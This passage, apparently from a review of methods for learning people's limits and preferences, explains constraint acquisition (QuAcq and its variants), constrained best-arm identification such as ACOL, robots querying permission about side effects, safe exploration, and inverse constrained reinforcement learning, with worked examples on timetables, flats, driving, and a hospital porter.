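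Linear weights can also transfer from one problem to another. A planner who accepts ten extra minutes to save a litre of fuel on Monday will probably accept the same trade on Tuesday, even if the stops are different. Defresne and colleagues trained their system on 50 sets of stops and tested it on 10 new ones, and the route results in the table above come from the new sets. The planner does not have to answer the questions again for the next day's deliveries, because the solver can use the old weights to find the best route for the new stops. This works only if the planner's priorities have stayed the same, an assumption built into the simulation.

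## The view that people recognise a violation but cannot state the rule

A hospital planner who has drawn up rotas for years can see that a new one is wrong, but may be unable to state the rule it breaks, or may state the rule without its exceptions. A solver can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down, so constraint acquisition tries to work out the rules from the planner's answers about examples.

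Those who need help stating their constraints are often organisations with plenty of expertise. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that hired a specialist to turn its program for detecting faults in Airbus electrical circuits into a set of constraints. A learner could have done this by questioning the old program. The learner needs no record of past solutions, so it can also work on problems that nobody has solved before. The constraints it learns can stay useful for many years, since a rule such as "no teacher takes two classes at once" still holds when the staff and rooms change.

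### Candidates and answers

The system and the person first need a shared vocabulary of variables and the values each can take. In a timetable, the variables might be meetings and the values time slots. The designer also chooses which types of rule to consider, such as "same slot" and "different slot". Applying every type to every pair of meetings gives the candidate set, which contains all the rules the system could learn. The rules the person actually applies form the target set, and the method assumes that they are all among the candidates.

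Each question shows an example, meaning a choice of values for some or all of the variables. The two possible answers have different effects:

- A "yes" deletes every candidate that the example violates, because a real rule would have made the person reject it.
- A "no" shows that at least one of the violated candidates is real, but not which one.

An example can be partial, such as a timetable with two meetings set for the morning and a third left open. A "yes" then means only that nothing is wrong so far. The person doesn't have to work out whether the rest of the timetable can be completed, which may be extremely hard. Partial examples are important because the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables if every example has to be complete.

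### QuAcq

The best-known method, QuAcq (short for "quick acquisition"), works as follows:

1. Generate an example that satisfies every rule learned so far but violates at least one remaining candidate. If there is no such example, stop.
2. If the person accepts it, delete the candidates it violates and go back to step 1.
3. If the person rejects it, ask about parts of the example until it is clear which variables are at fault.
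4. If several rules could link those variables, try other values for them until only one explanation is left. Add that rule and go back to step 1.

Suppose meetings X, Y and Z can each be in the morning or the afternoon. X and Y need the same manager, so they must be in different slots, and Z can be in either. There are six candidate rules, "same slot" and "different slot" for each of the three pairs.

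| Question | Answer | What follows | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. X, Y and Z all in the morning? | No | At least one "different slot" rule is real | All six |
| 2. X and Y in the morning, Z left open? | No | X and Y must be in different slots | Both rules for X and Z, both for Y and Z |
| 3. X and Z in the morning, Y in the afternoon? | Yes | X and Z may share a slot, Y and Z may differ | "X and Z same", "Y and Z different" |
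| 4. X in the morning, Y and Z in the afternoon? | Yes | X and Z may differ, Y and Z may share a slot | None |

Step 4 of the method requires no questions here, since "same slot" cannot explain why the person refuses to put X and Y together. With so few meetings, the method saves no effort. If we ignore which slot is the morning, there are only four different timetables, and the person could have judged them all. With 20 meetings, however, there are more than 500,000 such timetables and only 380 candidates.

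### Where the logarithm comes from

QuAcq finds the variables at fault by removing blocks of them. As *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) explains, if the person accepts what remains, the removed block must contain at least one variable that the broken rule involves. Suppose eight meetings are all in the morning and the only clash is between meetings 3 and 7. The person accepts meetings 1 to 4, so at least one of meetings 5 to 8 is involved. They also accept meetings 1 to 6 but reject 1 to 7, so meeting 7 is involved. Each question halved the number of candidates, so three questions narrowed eight meetings to one. The system then keeps meeting 7 in the example and searches for the other meeting in the same way, which takes four more questions. Checking the pairs one at a time could have taken 28 questions.

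In general, it takes log₂ n halvings to get from n variables to one. A rule that involves k variables needs k such searches, and a halving can cost a second question, so the limit is 2k log₂ n. For a rule about two of 64 variables, that is 24 questions, although there are 2,016 pairs. If the target set has m rules and the candidate set has b, Bessiere and colleagues prove that the total number of questions is at most proportional to

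m log n + b

The first term covers the searches that follow each "no". The second covers the "yes" answers, each of which deletes at least one candidate. The number k does not appear because the designer fixes its maximum in advance.

In the worst case, QuAcq asks at most log n times as many questions as the best possible method, where n is the number of meetings. The answers to q yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2^q sets of rules. With three or more slots and "different slot" rules, there are at least 2^(n²/4) sets of rules that each permit a different set of timetables. Any method may therefore need n²/4 questions, or 100 for 20 meetings.

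### How many questions this takes in practice

Bessiere and colleagues tested a revised version, QuAcq2, on puzzles and planning problems. A program that had the true rules answered all the questions.

| Problem | Rules in the target set | Candidates | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle about four families | 27 | 396 | 179 |
| Zebra puzzle | 64 | 2,700 | 561 |
| Frequencies for radio links | 125 | 12,250 | 1,168 |
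| Sudoku | 810 | 19,440 | 6,942 |

QuAcq2 asked far fewer questions than there were candidates, but nobody would answer 7,000 questions to teach a computer Sudoku. Newer methods ask fewer, but still too many for a person. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, GrowAcq, needed about 5,000 questions for Sudoku and 489 for an exam timetable. Such numbers are reasonable when an existing program answers the questions, as in the Airbus case.

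Bessiere and colleagues accept that their question totals can look unrealistic for human users, so they start from the rules that people can state. On a version of Sudoku with irregular blocks, supplying the row and column rules cut the number of questions from 6,880 to 1,715. On the radio problem, supplying 90 per cent of the rules cut it from 1,168 to 13. The system also has much less to search when a person can point to the part that is wrong or name the broken rule in their own words. Constraint acquisition is therefore most plausible as a supplement to the approach in the previous section. People would state the rules they can, and the system would ask about the rest.

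The basic version of QuAcq2 could also keep users waiting. It found the right rules for Sudoku but then spent more than an hour looking for one last question that would prove it had finished. A modified version solved this by asking about a smaller part of the timetable or grid whenever it could not find a full example within a second.

### Rules that fit by accident

Past solutions can replace many of the questions. If every old rota gives each nurse a day off after a night shift, a program can propose this as a rule. With only a few solutions, though, it will also propose rules that hold by coincidence. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small Sudoku learned from two solved grids. If the numbers on the main diagonal happen to be all different in both grids, the program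 will learn this as a rule.

Accidental rules are hard to notice because their only error is to exclude good solutions, which the person then never sees. Balafas and colleagues therefore test each proposed rule with an example that breaks it but satisfies all the other proposals. If the person accepts the example, the rule is wrong. A rejection makes the rule only slightly more credible, because the person may have rejected the example for breaking a rule that the system has not yet found. With the researchers' settings, a rule's probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.67 after one rejection, and it takes six rejections in a row to pass the threshold of 0.9.

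When a rule fails, the system tries narrower versions of it. Suppose it proposes that five quantities must add up to at most 20, but the true rule covers only four of them. The system drops the first, middle or last quantity and tests what remains, so it can keep the limit of 20 while correcting which quantities the limit covers. A final round of ordinary constraint acquisition looks for simple rules that are still missing.

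The researchers tried this on five problems, starting from five solutions to each. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the learned rules accepted, with and without the tests.

| Problem | Accepted without tests | Accepted with tests | Questions without | Questions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 82% | 100% | 450 | 808 |
| Champions League groups | 71% | 100% | 61 | 251 |
| Exam timetable | 64% | 100% | 124 | 172 |
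| Cloud servers | 39% | 100% | 145 | 351 |
| Nurse rota | 33% | 100% | 189 | 275 |

These percentages come from samples of 100 solutions, and the answers came from the true rules, not from people. In the paper's second set of results for the same setting, the untested rules do even worse on four of the five problems, accepting as few as 11 per cent of valid solutions for the cloud servers. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but both sets of results show that the tests are worth the extra questions. More past solutions also help. Sudoku took only 202 questions with 50 solved grids instead of five.

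The method depends on a model, trained on other problems, to estimate how likely each proposed rule is before the questions begin. Without this model, the rules learned for the cloud servers accepted only 21 per cent of valid solutions. The system can also accept a false rule without asking about it. If it can't build an example that breaks one proposal and satisfies the rest, it accepts that proposal as a consequence of the others, but some of the others may themselves be accidental.

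### Missing candidates and wrong answers

QuAcq's guarantee requires the true rules to be among the candidates. Suppose the three meetings have no manager in common but the building has only two rooms, so any two meetings can share a slot but all three cannot. No rule about a pair of meetings can express this. The person rejects a timetable with all three meetings in the morning, accepts X and Y together, and accepts X and Z together. The only remaining candidate that explains the rejection is "Y and Z in different slots", so the system learns that rule without asking about Y and Z together. The false rule excludes two of the six acceptable timetables.

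A slip can lead to the same three answers. In the original example, where X and Y share a manager, suppose the person accidentally accepts question 2. The system deletes the true rule and learns that Y and Z must differ. Even if all the remaining answers are correct, it then learns that X and Z must share a slot. Its final rules exclude half of the acceptable timetables, and the system cannot detect the mistake because no two answers contradict each other.

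Many researchers in this field assume that users' answers are correct. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* does not handle mislabelled examples, although it refers to separate work on noisy data and on questions that the user cannot answer. The next section covers work on learning a single constraint from noisy numerical feedback, where the method is designed to account for errors.

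Belmecheri and colleagues got some wrong answers when they replaced the person with a neural network. For each problem, they trained one network on 2,200 labelled examples, most of them partial, and let it answer the learner's questions. They also designed a simpler learner, FastCA, which tests one candidate rule at a time and shows only the variables in that rule, so a wrong answer affects only the rules for those variables. FastCA needs more questions than QuAcq (18,000 instead of 9,000 for Sudoku), but this hardly matters when a network answers them in a fraction of a second.

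With this network answering, FastCA's results were 81 to 98 per cent accurate across ten problems, and QuAcq's were 30 to 68 per cent accurate. A second network raised FastCA's range to 86 to 100 per cent but hardly helped QuAcq. The researchers conclude that errors spread in QuAcq because each step relies on the previous ones. The mistake with the three meetings shows that this can happen, but the results have another possible explanation. The second network learned from examples that covered exactly the variables of one rule, which is what FastCA asks about, whereas QuAcq often asks about larger parts of a solution. To produce those examples, the researchers also had to use the rules that the system was supposed to discover. The first network is therefore the fairer test of learning without a person, but somebody still has to label its 2,200 examples.

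### Learning soft constraints

Asking whether an option is acceptable cannot reveal soft constraints, because an acceptable option may break them. *Learning Max-CSPs via Active Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) adapts constraint acquisition to problems ("Max-CSPs") in which the best solution meets every hard constraint and as many soft ones as possible. The system first learns the hard constraints by asking yes-or-no questions. It then generates only examples that meet those constraints and asks preference queries about them.

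Many of these queries compare an example with a shortened version of itself. In the paper's illustration, a buyer would like a parking space. One description is of a house built in 2000 with parking and no garden, and the other is the same but doesn't mention parking. The buyer prefers the first, which shows that the extra detail fulfils a wish. If the longer description had said that there was no parking, the buyer should be indifferent, because the detail fulfils nothing. This convention is odd, because a real buyer might well prefer a house that could have parking to one that certainly doesn't.

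The search for the variables behind a wish again works by halving, but it looks for constraints that the example satisfies instead of ones it violates. In a worked case with eight variables, 28 candidates and two real wishes, the system needs nine questions to find which variables the first wish involves. Tsouros and Stergiou assume that every answer is correct, and acknowledge that starting with no known soft constraints takes many questions. Their algorithm finds which wishes a person has but does not measure how much each one matters. A system that has to trade parking against floor space would still need to learn the weights, for example with the methods in the previous section.

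### Rules that carry over to other sizes

QuAcq learns rules about particular variables, so a rule that meetings 3 and 7 must differ is no use next month, when the meetings are different. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* describes a tool that instead finds patterns that hold across several versions of a problem, such as "each row has the same total". The user supplies solutions and non-solutions for each version, along with its input data. After finding the patterns, the tool tries to work out the numbers in them from the input data.

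One of its test problems is to arrange v objects in blocks of k so that every pair of objects appears together in exactly λ blocks. A solution is a grid of zeros and ones with a row for each object and a column for each block. With six objects, blocks of three and λ equal to 2, the tool finds that every row adds up to 5, every column adds up to 3, and any two rows share ones in exactly two columns. The input data include the 3 and the 2 but not the 5, which equals λ(v − 1)/(k − 1), so a formula can supply the right row total for a grid of any size.

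The tool writes the rules as a program and in ordinary language, and the user can accept or reject some of them. This is easier for a planner than writing the rules or judging thousands of examples, because people may well recognise a correct rule they could not have stated. They can also catch an accidental rule before it excludes good solutions.

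## The view that only the limits relevant to the decision need learning

Constraint acquisition tries to recover all the rules, which makes sense for a hospital that will use them for years. Someone making a single decision needs much less. Suppose a system has learned that the person looking for a flat puts a weight of 0.7 on space, but it has no information about the rent limit. D has the highest utility, followed by A, B and C. The system asks whether D is acceptable, and the person says no. It then asks about A, and the person says yes, so it recommends A. The limit could still be anywhere between 1,400 and 1,900, and B, at 1,450, may or may not be within it, but this doesn't affect the recommendation because B has lower utility than A.

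Lindner and colleagues built a method on this idea for tasks in which the goal is easy to write down but learning the limits requires expensive human judgement. In one of their examples, a manufacturer wants to make the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95 per cent of customers will like. The manufacturer can work out the calories from the recipe, but has to bake the cookie and find tasters to learn whether people like it. In another, a car company is choosing between programs that steer a car. A computer can measure the travel time, but only people can judge whether the ride feels safe and comfortable. Mapping the whole boundary between acceptable and unacceptable options would waste most of that judgement. Once the manufacturer knows that enough customers like one cookie, for instance, it doesn't need to test any with more calories.

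### The formal problem

The researchers call this task constrained linear best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each option is an arm, and pulling the arm means testing the option once. An option has a list x of d numerical features, and the aim is to find

x* = the option with the highest θ·x among those with φ·x ≤ τ

The system is given the weights θ, which describe the goal. It is not given the weights φ, which determine an option's cost, or τ, the limit on that cost. (Earlier formulas used φ for the features themselves.) Each test of an option returns its cost plus random error. The system may test unacceptable options while it learns, because the tests take place in a simulator or a tasting room. Only the final recommendation has to be acceptable.

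### How many questions any method needs

A recommendation x* can be wrong in two ways. Either x* is unacceptable, or some better option is acceptable. A method therefore has to settle the status of x* and of everything that beats it, which for the flats means A and D. Lindner and colleagues turn this into a lower bound that applies to every method:

expected queries ≥ 2 log(1 / 2.4δ) × max over x with θ·x ≥ θ·x* of [ s²(x) / (φ·x − τ)² ]

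Here δ is the chance of error that the user will tolerate. At 5 per cent, the first factor is about 4.2. The denominator is the squared distance between the option's cost and the limit. The numerator, s²(x), determines how quickly the method learns the cost of x, because the estimate has a variance of s²(x)/n after n queries. It is smaller if the method uses a larger share of its queries on x or on options with similar features. It is therefore hard to settle whether an option is within the limit if its cost is close to the limit and querying other options gives little information about it.

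In the worst case, the second factor grows to d/C², where C is the distance of the closest option from the limit. Suppose there are d options, each with its own feature, so that testing one reveals nothing about the others. If the method divides n queries evenly, each option gets n/d of them, and the average of those answers is off by about √(d/n). To tell which side of the limit an option is on, this error must be no larger than C, so n must be at least d/C². Halving C quadruples this minimum. With ten features, for example, it rises from 1,000 to 4,000 queries when C falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

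These figures assume that the random error has a standard deviation of 1, which is ten times the larger of the two distances. More consistent answers would greatly reduce the figures, but no number of answers would settle whether an option exactly on the limit is acceptable. A practical system would at some point stop asking questions and recommend a slightly worse option that is clearly acceptable. Lindner and colleagues suggest a variant that does this when the budget for questions runs out.

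### Adaptive Constraint Learning

Their algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), keeps a list of "open" options that might still change the recommendation. Every option is open at the start.

1. Use the answers so far to compute a confidence interval for each option's cost, a range that very probably contains the true value.
2. Remove an option from the list if its whole interval is within the limit (it is surely acceptable), if its whole interval is above the limit (it is surely unacceptable), or if a surely acceptable option does better on the goal (it is surely worse).
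3. If the list is empty, stop and recommend the best of the surely acceptable options.
4. Otherwise, choose queries that shrink the widest interval on the list as much as possible, and go back to step 1.

Suppose that the person looking for a flat can say only roughly how far each rent is from what they can pay. After a few answers, the system might have these intervals:

| Flat | Utility | Rent compared with the limit | Status |
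|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.95 | 150 to 650 above | Surely unacceptable |
| A | 0.69 | 260 below to 60 above | Open |
| B | 0.53 | 200 below to 100 above | Open |
| C | 0.41 | 350 to 50 below | Surely acceptable |

A has the wider interval of the two open flats, so the system asks about A. If the answers narrow its interval to between 170 and 30 below the limit, A is certain to be acceptable. B then drops out because it is worse than A, even if B's interval still extends above the limit. The list is now empty, so the system recommends A.

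ACOL works in rounds, each of which halves the guaranteed width of the intervals on the list and takes roughly four times as many queries as the one before. When C is 0.05, the list is empty after at most five rounds. Lindner and colleagues prove that the final recommendation is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the number of queries matches the worst case apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires the algorithm to discard all earlier answers at the start of each round, which is wasteful when people have supplied them. A greedy version, G-ACOL, keeps every answer and asks about the open option with the widest interval. Its guarantee is weaker because the intervals have to be wider when each question depends on the previous answers.

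A method that reduces uncertainty evenly across all the options also achieves the worst-case result of d/C², so that result does not show that concentrating on relevant options saves queries. Any saving has to come from problems in which most of the boundary is irrelevant, and the researchers designed one of their tests this way. In the version with ten features, nine of the eleven options are clearly acceptable but worthless. The other two have costs of 0.95 and 1.05, with a limit of 1. Only these two matter, so the second factor in the lower bound is 400, not 4,000. As the researchers added irrelevant features, the number of queries ACOL needed did not increase, while the even method and random querying needed more.

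In another test, with randomly generated options, ACOL again needed fewer queries than those two methods. It came close to an oracle that used the true costs to plan its queries. The simple rule from the start of this section, which always asks about the best option still open, also did well. With narrower intervals than the theory requires, it beat G-ACOL on the random options, but it was not consistently better in other tests.

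### The driving simulator

Lindner and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated car on a three-lane road, where the goal is to drive at a set speed. The cost is a weighted sum of several kinds of bad driving, including leaving the road, speeding, reversing and, with the largest weight, getting too close to other cars. The system has to choose from driving programs prepared in advance, and in each query it asks whether one of them is acceptable.

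ACOL needed about 100,000 queries to find the right program with its guarantee, and the other methods with guarantees needed more. The researchers then adjusted the width of the intervals, which reduced the number of queries to about 1,000. The adjusted methods have no guarantee, although above a certain width they always found the right program. The researchers could check this because they knew the right program, but a car company would not know it and so could not check.

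A program simulated the answers, with nobody riding in the car or watching it. It answered each query at random, with a chance of "unacceptable" that rose with the true cost, so a driving program exactly on the limit got each answer half the time. Repeated queries about the same driving program therefore kept adding information. A real passenger who has just called a ride acceptable will probably say so again, so asking ten more times would reveal little. The model fits a company surveying many passengers better than it fits a system learning one person's limits. Such a company could collect a thousand answers, while a single person with a firm limit may need to answer only a few questions, as with the flats.

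The experiment also has only one limit, on the total cost. A car can briefly break one rule if it drives well otherwise, so the model cannot represent a passenger who refuses ever to leave the road. Lindner and colleagues expect the theory to extend to several separate limits but leave this to future work.

### When the goal also needs testing

ACOL assumes that the goal is known, but in drug development, chemists have to measure a compound's potency as well as its toxicity and solubility. They can run each test separately, so *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) lets the system choose both which option to test and which property to test.

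Two obvious strategies waste tests. Checking every compound for safety first spends many tests on weak compounds that are close to the toxicity limit. Ranking all compounds by potency first spends many tests comparing strong compounds that are plainly toxic. A better method rejects a compound for toxicity or insufficient potency, whichever is easier to establish.

The number of tests needed to establish a difference is roughly proportional to one over the square of that difference. Suppose that potency and toxicity are measured on scales from 0 to 1, with a toxicity limit of 0.5. A compound has a toxicity of 0.9 and is 0.05 less potent than the best safe compound. Rejecting it for its potency takes a number of tests proportional to 1/0.05², or 400. Rejecting it for its toxicity takes a number proportional to 1/0.4², or about 6. Failing one limit is enough to reject a compound, but testing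 must show that the best safe compound meets every limit and is more potent than the next-best safe one.

Cai and Kandasamy add up these amounts to get a lower bound for any method, with the same factor of 2 log(1 / 2.4δ) as before. Their algorithm approaches this bound as the tolerated chance of error shrinks. In each step it chooses up to two promising options, tests their performance, and tests each for at most one limit, favouring limits that the option seems likely to break. It needed fewer tests than earlier algorithms on artificial problems and on real drug-discovery data. For a system that questions people, this suggests asking "do you like it?" about some options and "could you accept it?" about others, instead of asking both about every option.

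People also tend to stop answering before a system is certain enough. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, fix the number of queries in advance and aim to make the final recommendation as reliable as possible. Each query returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a plausible set of weights under which its current recommendation would be wrong, and shifts its queries towards options that would reveal the mistake. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of queries, at the fastest rate any method can achieve. Doubling a large budget roughly squares the chance of error, for example from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. However, this result applies to large budgets and guarantees little for a system that can ask only 20 questions.

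When there are several limits, difficulty also depends on which ones affect the choice. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) finds that the minimum number of queries depends on the active constraints, those that stop the system from choosing something better. This supports the case for ignoring the others, but the system has to use uncertain estimates to work out which constraints are active.

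*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach to learning preferences, choosing queries close to the boundary where a person's preference changes. Its method beat random querying in a simulated human–robot system, and its relative advantage grew when the answers were noisier. As in the driving test, no real people took part, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when people get tired or change their minds.

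### Asking permission to change things

The same reasoning applies to a robot that plans a series of actions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a person who asks a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as possible but says nothing about the carpet, boxes and doors on the way. Some features of the building are free (the robot may change them), some are locked (it must not), and the rest are unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the person gives permission.

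The quickest route to the switch would dirty the carpet. The other useful routes all involve opening a particular door, and two also involve moving a box. The building has another door and another box, but the best route never changes them, whatever the person permits, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

To find the relevant features, the planning program first computes the best route as if everything were permitted. It records which unknown features this route changes, forbids those changes in various combinations, and plans again. It stops when it has covered every combination of the features found so far and no new features appear. In the example, this leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. The program can skip 11 of the 16 combinations of these four, because a route it has already found would still be the best.

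If the robot may interrupt the person only once, to ask about a fixed number of features, Zhang and colleagues choose the set by minimax regret, where regret is how much better the robot's route could have been had it asked about a different set. They tested this on 1,500 randomly generated floors with ten carpets each. The method's advantage over a simpler method, which adds features to the question greedily, was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. A poor choice of question can make the robot miss a better route, but it cannot make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change.

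This method assumes that the robot already has a permitted route and wants a faster one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot doesn't yet know of a permitted route. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds such a route or proves that there isn't one. Suppose two routes both cross a carpet, and then one requires opening a door and the other requires moving a box. The chance of permission is 0.5 for the carpet and 0.6 each for the door and the box.

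Starting with the carpet takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for starting with the door, even though the person is more likely to agree to the door. Asking about the carpet first takes fewer questions because a refusal rules out both routes at once. If the person agrees, the robot asks about the door, and then about the box if necessary.

The researchers' scoring rule produces this order because it gives credit for progress towards either outcome. A refusal about the carpet would rule out both routes. Permission would remove one of the two obstacles to finding a route; the other is that the door and the box might both be locked. The carpet's score is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. The door is on one of the two routes and is part of one of the two obstacles, so it scores 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × ½ = 0.5.

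The rule does less well if the chance of permission is 0.9 for the carpet and 0.1 for the door and the box. It still starts with the carpet, which takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the door takes 2.09, because the door and the box will probably both be refused, which rules out every route. A more elaborate rule, which also estimates the chance that a permitted route exists, starts with the door. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, both rules asked close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time, far longer than either rule took.

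Both papers assume that permission for one feature reveals nothing about the others. But a person who forbids muddy wheels on one carpet will probably forbid them on the next, so a system that used this pattern would need to ask fewer questions. Both papers also rely on a list that includes everything the person might mind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers robots whose model of the world is missing some of these effects. If the model does not represent dirt on a rug, the robot may push a box across the rug without asking. The paper suggests learning about such effects from the person's feedback, or changing the surroundings so that the effects do less harm.

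### Staying within the limits while learning

Asking about an unacceptable option is usually harmless. A person can say that flat D is too expensive without renting it. But if the system can only find out by driving a real passenger or giving a patient a dose, the person can refuse only after the option has been tried. *Pure Exploration Beyond Reward Feedback* (2025) therefore separates constraints on the final recommendation from constraints on what the system may try while learning.

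*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) names three earlier methods that must meet the limit throughout. The best known is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from at least one option known to be safe, assumes that similar options have similar costs, and tries a new option only when the results so far imply that the option is safe. In the flats example, such a method could start from C at 1,300 and move up to A and then B, but it would not try D. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) cites later work of this kind on quadrotor drones and other robots.

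These methods need stronger assumptions than ACOL. Lindner and colleagues point out that some require a convex set of options, meaning any blend of two options is also an option. That is reasonable for doses or motor settings, but not for flats. Another method needs to be able to vary each feature separately. A safe method may also get stuck if the best option is unlike anything it can show to be safe. When Lindner and colleagues adapted one to their own tests, it got stuck in all but the one they had designed to suit it.

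That test had ten options spaced evenly between 0 and 1. Each option's reward and cost both equaled its position, and the limit on cost was 0.25. The safe method found the right option but needed many more queries than G-ACOL. Random error matters less when the cost being measured is large, so a query about the option at 1 gives roughly 20 times as much information as one about the best permitted option. The safe method could not ask about the option at 1 because it is over the limit. The extra queries are reasonable when a violation would hurt someone, but wasteful when the person only has to imagine the option.

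A person can also demonstrate acceptable behaviour so that the system does not have to experiment. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that selects informative demonstrations based on the remaining uncertainty about the constraint. It needs no examples of violations, so it suits robots that could injure someone.

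## The view that constraints should be inferred from demonstrations and comparisons

Some researchers want systems to learn limits from what people avoid doing, or from their judgements about which behaviour is safer, because people may not think to state every rule they follow. For example, a hospital porter may never wheel a trolley past rooms where patients are sleeping, even when that is the shortest way. The porter might not think of this unwritten rule if a robot's designer asked what the robot must avoid, and the designer could not ask about it directly without already suspecting it. But the designer could infer it from seeing the porter repeatedly take a longer route for no visible reason.

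The case for inferring constraints from behaviour is strongest when the limits change with the circumstances. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a motorway, where drivers can leave a smaller gap when traffic is slow and dense but need a larger one when it is fast or the weather is bad. A system that asked drivers for acceptable gaps would have to ask about many combinations of speed, traffic and weather. Few drivers could answer in metres, though they can easily show how they merge.

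### Inferring a rule from a detour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the goal as known and infers which constraint the person was obeying. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) argue for this approach in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* on the grounds that the task is often easy to write down as a reward, while the things to avoid are not. In their example, two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the lower one. The simulator has no lion, so a program trained there takes the lower bridge, which is shorter. An expert who has seen the lion takes the upper bridge. The system can infer from the expert's choice that the lower bridge is off limits, without learning why.

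The learner has to know the goal because a detour has more than one explanation. The porter might be avoiding one corridor or might prefer the other. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that fixing the reward makes the problem manageable.

The method began with Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who look for the constraint that makes the observed behaviour most likely. They assume that a person chooses among all possible routes in roughly the way that the Bradley–Terry model describes a choice between two options:

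P(route) = exp(β R(route)) / Z(C) if the route obeys the constraint C, and 0 if it does not

R is the total reward of a route, and β again describes how consistently the person picks high-reward routes. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over every route that C permits, so the probabilities add up to 1. The model is called maximum-entropy because it assumes nothing about the person's choices beyond their tendency to earn reward.

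Forbidding a place the person went to gives the demonstration a probability of zero. Forbidding one they avoided removes alternative routes, which makes Z smaller and the demonstration more likely. The best constraint therefore rules out as much of the behavior the system expected as possible, without ruling out anything the person did.

Suppose the porter's corridor is a grid with two rows of four squares. The porter starts at S, at the left end of the lower row, and has to reach G at the right end. Squares X and Y lie between them. Going straight through X and Y takes three moves, but the porter goes up, along the upper row and down, which takes five. Each move subtracts one point of reward, and β is 1. If we count only routes that never visit a square twice, there are eight.

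| Forbidden squares | Routes left | Chance of the porter's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7% |
| X | 2 | 50% |
| Y | 2 | 50% |
| X and Y | 1 | 100% |

If nothing is forbidden, the model assigns the direct route a probability of 55 per cent, so the detour is surprising. It is much less surprising if either X or Y is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the likelihood of the demonstrations. They tested the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking. For the recordings, they learned the reward from people walking through an empty room, then inferred an obstacle's location from later recordings made with the obstacle in place.

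### The loop between policy and constraint

Listing all the routes is possible in a small grid but not for a car or a walking robot. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the list of forbidden squares with a neural network that gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
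2. Compare its behaviour with the expert's. Lower the network's score where the policy goes and the expert does not, and raise it where the expert goes.

The loop stops when the policy behaves like the expert. In the corridor, the first policy goes straight through X and Y. The porter never uses those squares, so their scores fall, and the next policy has to take another route. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that this works in large, continuous problems, and that the learned constraints carry over to agents with different bodies or goals.

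The method is meant to find hard constraints, but its first step has to treat them as slightly soft. The network's scores never reach exactly 1, so every action has some small cost, and a cost limit of zero would rule out all behaviour. Anwar and colleagues therefore set the limit slightly above zero and enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier.

The loop may also learn a different constraint from the one the person had in mind. A porter with a heavy trolley must not hit a glass door, but also avoids moving fast two metres in front of it, because the trolley could not stop in time. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with a proof and experiments, that this kind of learning recovers the set of all states from which failure can no longer be avoided, as well as the failures themselves. This larger set is called a "backward reachable tube". It depends on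 how quickly the trolley can stop, so a constraint learned from a light trolley could be too lax for a heavy one. This is a reason for caution about moving learned constraints from one robot to another.

### Why several constraints fit the same behaviour

The porter's route would be one of the shortest permitted if X, Y or both were forbidden, so a single trip cannot show which rule is real. More trips along the same route help only partly. Under the model, ten such trips have a probability of about one in a thousand if only X is forbidden, and of 1 if both are. But likelihood favours longer lists of forbidden squares whether or not they are real. In a larger building, forbidding any room the porter never entered would rule out a few more alternative routes, so the most likely constraint would be "do only what the porter did".

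Researchers therefore look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pushes the network's scores towards "allowed". This helps avoid forbidding good options, but it relies on an assumption about rules in general rather than evidence about the particular rule being learned. If the porter must avoid both squares, a preference for fewer forbidden squares could wrongly leave one of them allowed.

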